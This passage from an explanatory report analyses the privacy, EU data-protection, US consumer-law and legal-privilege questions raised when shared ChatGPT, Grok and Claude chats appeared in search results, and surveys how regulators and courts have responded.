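The critics' argument about share dialogs is weaker when a recipient posts a link on a public forum, because no wording in the dialog can prevent that. Separate options for sharing and search indexing can still be misunderstood, as ChatGPT's checkbox showed, and the critics don't know how many people misread any of these dialogs.

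Lawyers and economists sometimes assign responsibility to whoever could have prevented the harm most easily. For search listings, that is the chatbot company, because it can cover every share page with one correctly configured instruction, whereas each user would have to learn how search indexes work and Google would have to guess what each page was for. If a recipient pastes a link into a Reddit thread and people read the chat from there, responsibility shifts to the recipient, who could have avoided that harm by not posting the link.

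### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity helps explain why users felt wronged even though anyone could open their pages. Nissenbaum, a philosopher who studies information technology, set out the theory in a 2004 article and in the book *Privacy in Context* (2010). People give information in a particular setting, such as a medical appointment or a friendship, and each setting has norms about where the information may go. Passing it on violates privacy if it breaks those norms. To judge a case, Nissenbaum looks at whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared.

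Suppose a woman sends her sister a link to a chat about leaving her husband, and both understand that it stays between them. Once Google lists the page, anyone can find the same information through search, with no expectation that they will be discreet. The woman's agreement to tell her sister isn't consent to tell everyone. Her husband, whom the chat also describes, didn't agree to either.

People use chatbots to think out loud about work, health and legal problems, as Nolan points out, so a shared chat is typically more sensitive than a shared document. Unlike most people writing a report, someone describing symptoms to Claude may not have other readers in mind.

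Defenders of the companies can reply that an open web page is public because nothing restricts access to it, and that by a long-standing norm of the web, anyone may read, link to or index such a page. On this view, the woman made the chat public when she created the link, whatever she and her sister understood, and she could have copied the text into an email if she wanted discretion.

The reply works well for Google, which can see the page but not the understanding between the sisters. It works less well for the chatbot company, which provides a button for sending a chat to someone and knows that people use it that way. The company can also use a noindex instruction to ask search engines to leave shared chats out of their results, as users expect.

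Nissenbaum's side faces a difficulty because her theory relies on norms that people already share, and the norms for secret links are unsettled. Many people have learned from years of unlisted videos and shared documents that a link is for those who receive it, but many engineers learned the opposite. Lucas S., a commenter on Schneier's post, sided with the engineers but argued that if a chat opens without a login, the company should treat sharing as publication and therefore warn users beforehand, list their active links and let them revoke a link quickly.

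### Whether pressing "share" is enough under EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR; *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) applies to any company that offers services to people in the EU. Fortune (2025) mentioned it in connection with Grok, citing general principles such as data minimisation and informed consent. Article 25(2) is more relevant to share links because it requires companies to ensure that, by default, they don't make personal data accessible "without the individual's intervention to an indefinite number of natural persons".

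A company would argue that pressing "share" is such an intervention. The chat is private by default and stays private until the user acts. The article also requires only an intervention, which is a lower standard than consent. The GDPR defines consent as freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous.

The company could also deny that an unguessable link makes a chat accessible to an indefinite number of people. In a similar case, a website where people share snippets of text by link, a contributor to the forum Law Stack Exchange thinks the site would need the user's consent before numbering the snippets in sequence or telling search engines to crawl them. This suggests that a random address might be acceptable if the site doesn't invite crawlers. The answer has no legal authority, but it distinguishes consent to create the link from consent to let search engines crawl it, and a regulator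 would have to consider both.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, says in its guidelines on Article 25 that people should have the chance to intervene before a company makes their data available on the open internet. It adds that search engines may spread the data further than anyone intended. A user who believes that a link goes only to one friend hasn't really had the chance to intervene. However, the guidelines don't bind courts.

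A 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, supports the same conclusion. Article 9 of the GDPR gives less protection to sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or sex life, once a person has "manifestly" made it public. The court held that clicking a "Like" or "Share" button does this only if the person has explicitly chosen beforehand, knowing the facts, to make the data accessible to an unlimited number of people. The judgment doesn't settle how Article 25 applies, but it would be odd if a click too ambiguous to make a diagnosis public under Article 9 were a complete defence under Article 25.

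On this reading, OpenAI has the best defence for the chats whose users ticked its checkbox, if the label was clear enough. Anthropic could say that it tried to keep search engines out, although a regulator might answer that Google's documentation had long warned against relying on a crawler block. xAI's position is the weakest, since its 2025 share button gave users no notice or choice, and the unshared chats that the IMDEA researchers could open involved no intervention by the user. Oliveira and colleagues analysed the legal status of such open pages in their paper and notified the relevant data protection authorities.

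All of this assumes that the user is the person whose data became public. In Article 25(2), "the individual" means the person the data describes, who may be a colleague or patient mentioned in the chat who did nothing to share it. The GDPR exempts purely personal activity, but the Court of Justice held in *Lindqvist* (2003), under an earlier law, that this exemption doesn't cover publishing other people's details on the internet for anyone to read. A user who shares such a chat could therefore have legal duties of their own.

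Employers could also bear some responsibility. Mishcon de Reya advises organisations to follow their data breach procedures if an employee publishes a client's details through a Claude link. Under the GDPR, an organisation normally has 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

A company that breaches Article 25 risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

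### Erasure and delisting

Article 17 gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, such as when they withdraw the consent a company relied on to process it. If the company has made the data public, Article 17(2) also requires it to take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to inform others processing the data that the person wants links to it and copies of it erased.

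Emailing the Internet Archive about a shared chat would take little effort, but OpenAI had apparently not done so when it asked Google to remove the listed chats in 2025. That doesn't show a breach of Article 17(2), because the duty to pass on an erasure request begins only when someone makes a valid one. The dispute about responsibility also matters here, because OpenAI could argue that the user, not the company, made the chat public. If it won that argument, it would have no duty to pass on the request.

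A company that complies with Article 17(2) of the GDPR still can't guarantee that the copies disappear. It has to inform the others who hold copies, but they may have grounds for refusing to delete them. The GDPR makes exceptions for freedom of expression and for some archiving and research, and it probably doesn't apply at all to a private person who keeps a screenshot on their phone.

People in the EU can also ask a search engine directly to remove a result. The Court of Justice recognised this right in *Google Spain* (2014), a case about a man whose old debts appeared when people searched for his name. The search engine has to weigh the person's privacy against the public's interest in the information, but it may have to remove the result even if the page is lawful and stays online.

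The judgment also undermines Google's claim that indexing is the publisher's responsibility. The court held that a search engine is responsible for the personal data it processes even if the publisher could have used robots.txt or noindex and didn't. In the EU, then, the publisher and the search engine can both be responsible for the same listing.

Delisting would have helped only some of the people in these episodes, because the right covers searches for a person's name. A Grok user whose name appeared in the indexed text of a chat could have requested it, but the chat would still have appeared in a site: search. Google generally hadn't indexed the text of Claude's shared chats, so a search for a name in one was unlikely to find it. For most users, turning off the link was quicker and more effective.

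### Deceptive design in US consumer law

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mainly on section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under the commission's long-standing policy, a design is deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that affects their decisions. The company need not have intended to mislead anyone.

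The FTC looks at the overall impression a design gives, so "anyone with the link" isn't a complete defence, even though it was literally true. The commission took this approach against the payment app Venmo, which published users' transactions to a public feed by default. It alleged that Venmo had misled people about how to keep payments private, because changing what looked like the main privacy setting wasn't always enough. Venmo's owner, PayPal, settled the case in 2018.

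The omission in the share dialogs was arguably just as important to users, since few people would send a friend a chat about an illness if they thought it might appear on Google. Proving that reasonable users misunderstood would be harder. The FTC could use Dane Stuckey's admission about accidental sharing as evidence against OpenAI.

An unfairness claim requires a substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. Grok again looks most vulnerable to such a claim, because its users could have kept their conversations out of search results only by not sharing them, and most of them gained nothing from the lack of a noindex instruction.

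Some state laws address deceptive design more directly. California's privacy law, for example, doesn't recognise consent obtained through a "dark pattern", an interface that substantially impairs people's ability to choose.

### Legal privilege and *United States v. Heppner*

In one of the Claude chats that surfaced in July 2026, someone asked whether lawyers in Kansas must report their own suspected ethical violations. An article on the legal site Mondaq describes the person as a lawyer and uses the case to discuss how a share link might affect legal privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients from disclosure in court.

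No court has answered that question. The closest case is *United States v. Heppner*, in which federal agents seized 31 documents recording the defendant Bradley Heppner's conversations with Claude. Heppner already had lawyers, but he researched his case with the chatbot on his own initiative and later gave the lawyers what he had learned. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan ruled that prosecutors could use the documents.

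Rakoff gave three reasons. Claude isn't a lawyer, so the conversations weren't between a lawyer and a client. Heppner's lawyers hadn't written the documents or asked for them, so the separate protection for lawyers' preparatory work didn't apply. And Heppner couldn't reasonably expect confidentiality, because the platform's privacy policy allowed the company to train on his conversations and disclose them to third parties, including the government.

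Heppner hadn't published anything through a share link, but Mondaq argues that the ruling still matters for shared chats. If typing into a consumer chatbot is enough to lose confidentiality, a lawyer will struggle to describe creating a public page as a reasonable precaution. The warning is sensible, but the ruling gives it limited support. Heppner's claim would have failed on the other two problems even if the privacy policy had promised secrecy, and a trial judge's decision doesn't bind other courts.

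Other judges have taken different approaches. On the day Rakoff announced his ruling, a federal court in Michigan refused in *Warner v. Gilbarco* to make a plaintiff acting as her own lawyer hand over her ChatGPT materials. In March, a court in Colorado cited both cases in *Morgan v. V2X* and restricted uploads of confidential case material to consumer AI tools.

The American Bar Association's 2024 ethics opinion on generative AI covers what lawyers type into these tools but not what they share from them. Mondaq advises lawyers never to create a public link to a chat about a client's case. Chats can also be valuable evidence in ordinary business disputes. In *Fortis Advisors v. Krafton*, a Delaware judge described a chief executive who used ChatGPT to plan how to avoid a $250 million payment and later deleted some of the logs. An opponent could find such a conversation through a public link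 without asking a court for it. Mishcon de Reya advises organisations to preserve addresses, screenshots and logs before taking a shared chat down, and anyone already in a dispute should do the same.

### What regulators and courts have done

By early December 2026, no regulator was publicly known to have fined a company or opened a formal investigation over the share links in the ChatGPT, Grok or Claude episodes, and no court was known to have ruled on them. Regulators don't announce every inquiry, so one may be under way, perhaps in response to the IMDEA researchers' notification.

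Hong Kong's privacy regulator, the PCPD, reacted to the ChatGPT episode within days but took no enforcement action. Its statement, *Privacy Commissioner’s Office Offers 10 Tips to Users* (2025), refers to an unnamed large AI platform that "shared the chat history" of its users externally. This wording puts the responsibility on the company, but all ten tips are for users and their parents or teachers. None of them explains how to find or delete a share link. The closest tip is to opt out of "sharing chat history", but that option concerns AI training.

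Two regulatory inquiries and a lawsuit involve the same companies but do not concern share links. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2025) opened an inquiry into the use of public posts on X to train Grok. In February 2026 it opened another into sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot, according to JURIST's *Ireland opens investigation into X's Grok images* (2026). *Couture v. OpenAI*, a proposed class action filed in California in May 2026, accuses OpenAI of sending users' queries to Meta and Google through tracking code, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT sued over secret data transfers to Meta and Google* (2026). Tracking may be easier to sue over than share links, because users don't press a button to send their queries to Meta.

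Two organisations that monitor corporate conduct and AI incidents recorded the 2026 Claude episode, but their entries have no legal force. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre republished part of 404 Media's report under the headline *Anthropic criticized for privacy-by-design failures due to alleged exposure of user data* (Cox, 2026). The OECD's incident monitor lists the episode as *Claude AI Shared Chats Expose Sensitive Data via Google Search* and classifies it as an incident that caused actual harm. An AI system wrote that assessment, and the page warns readers not to treat it as the OECD's official view.
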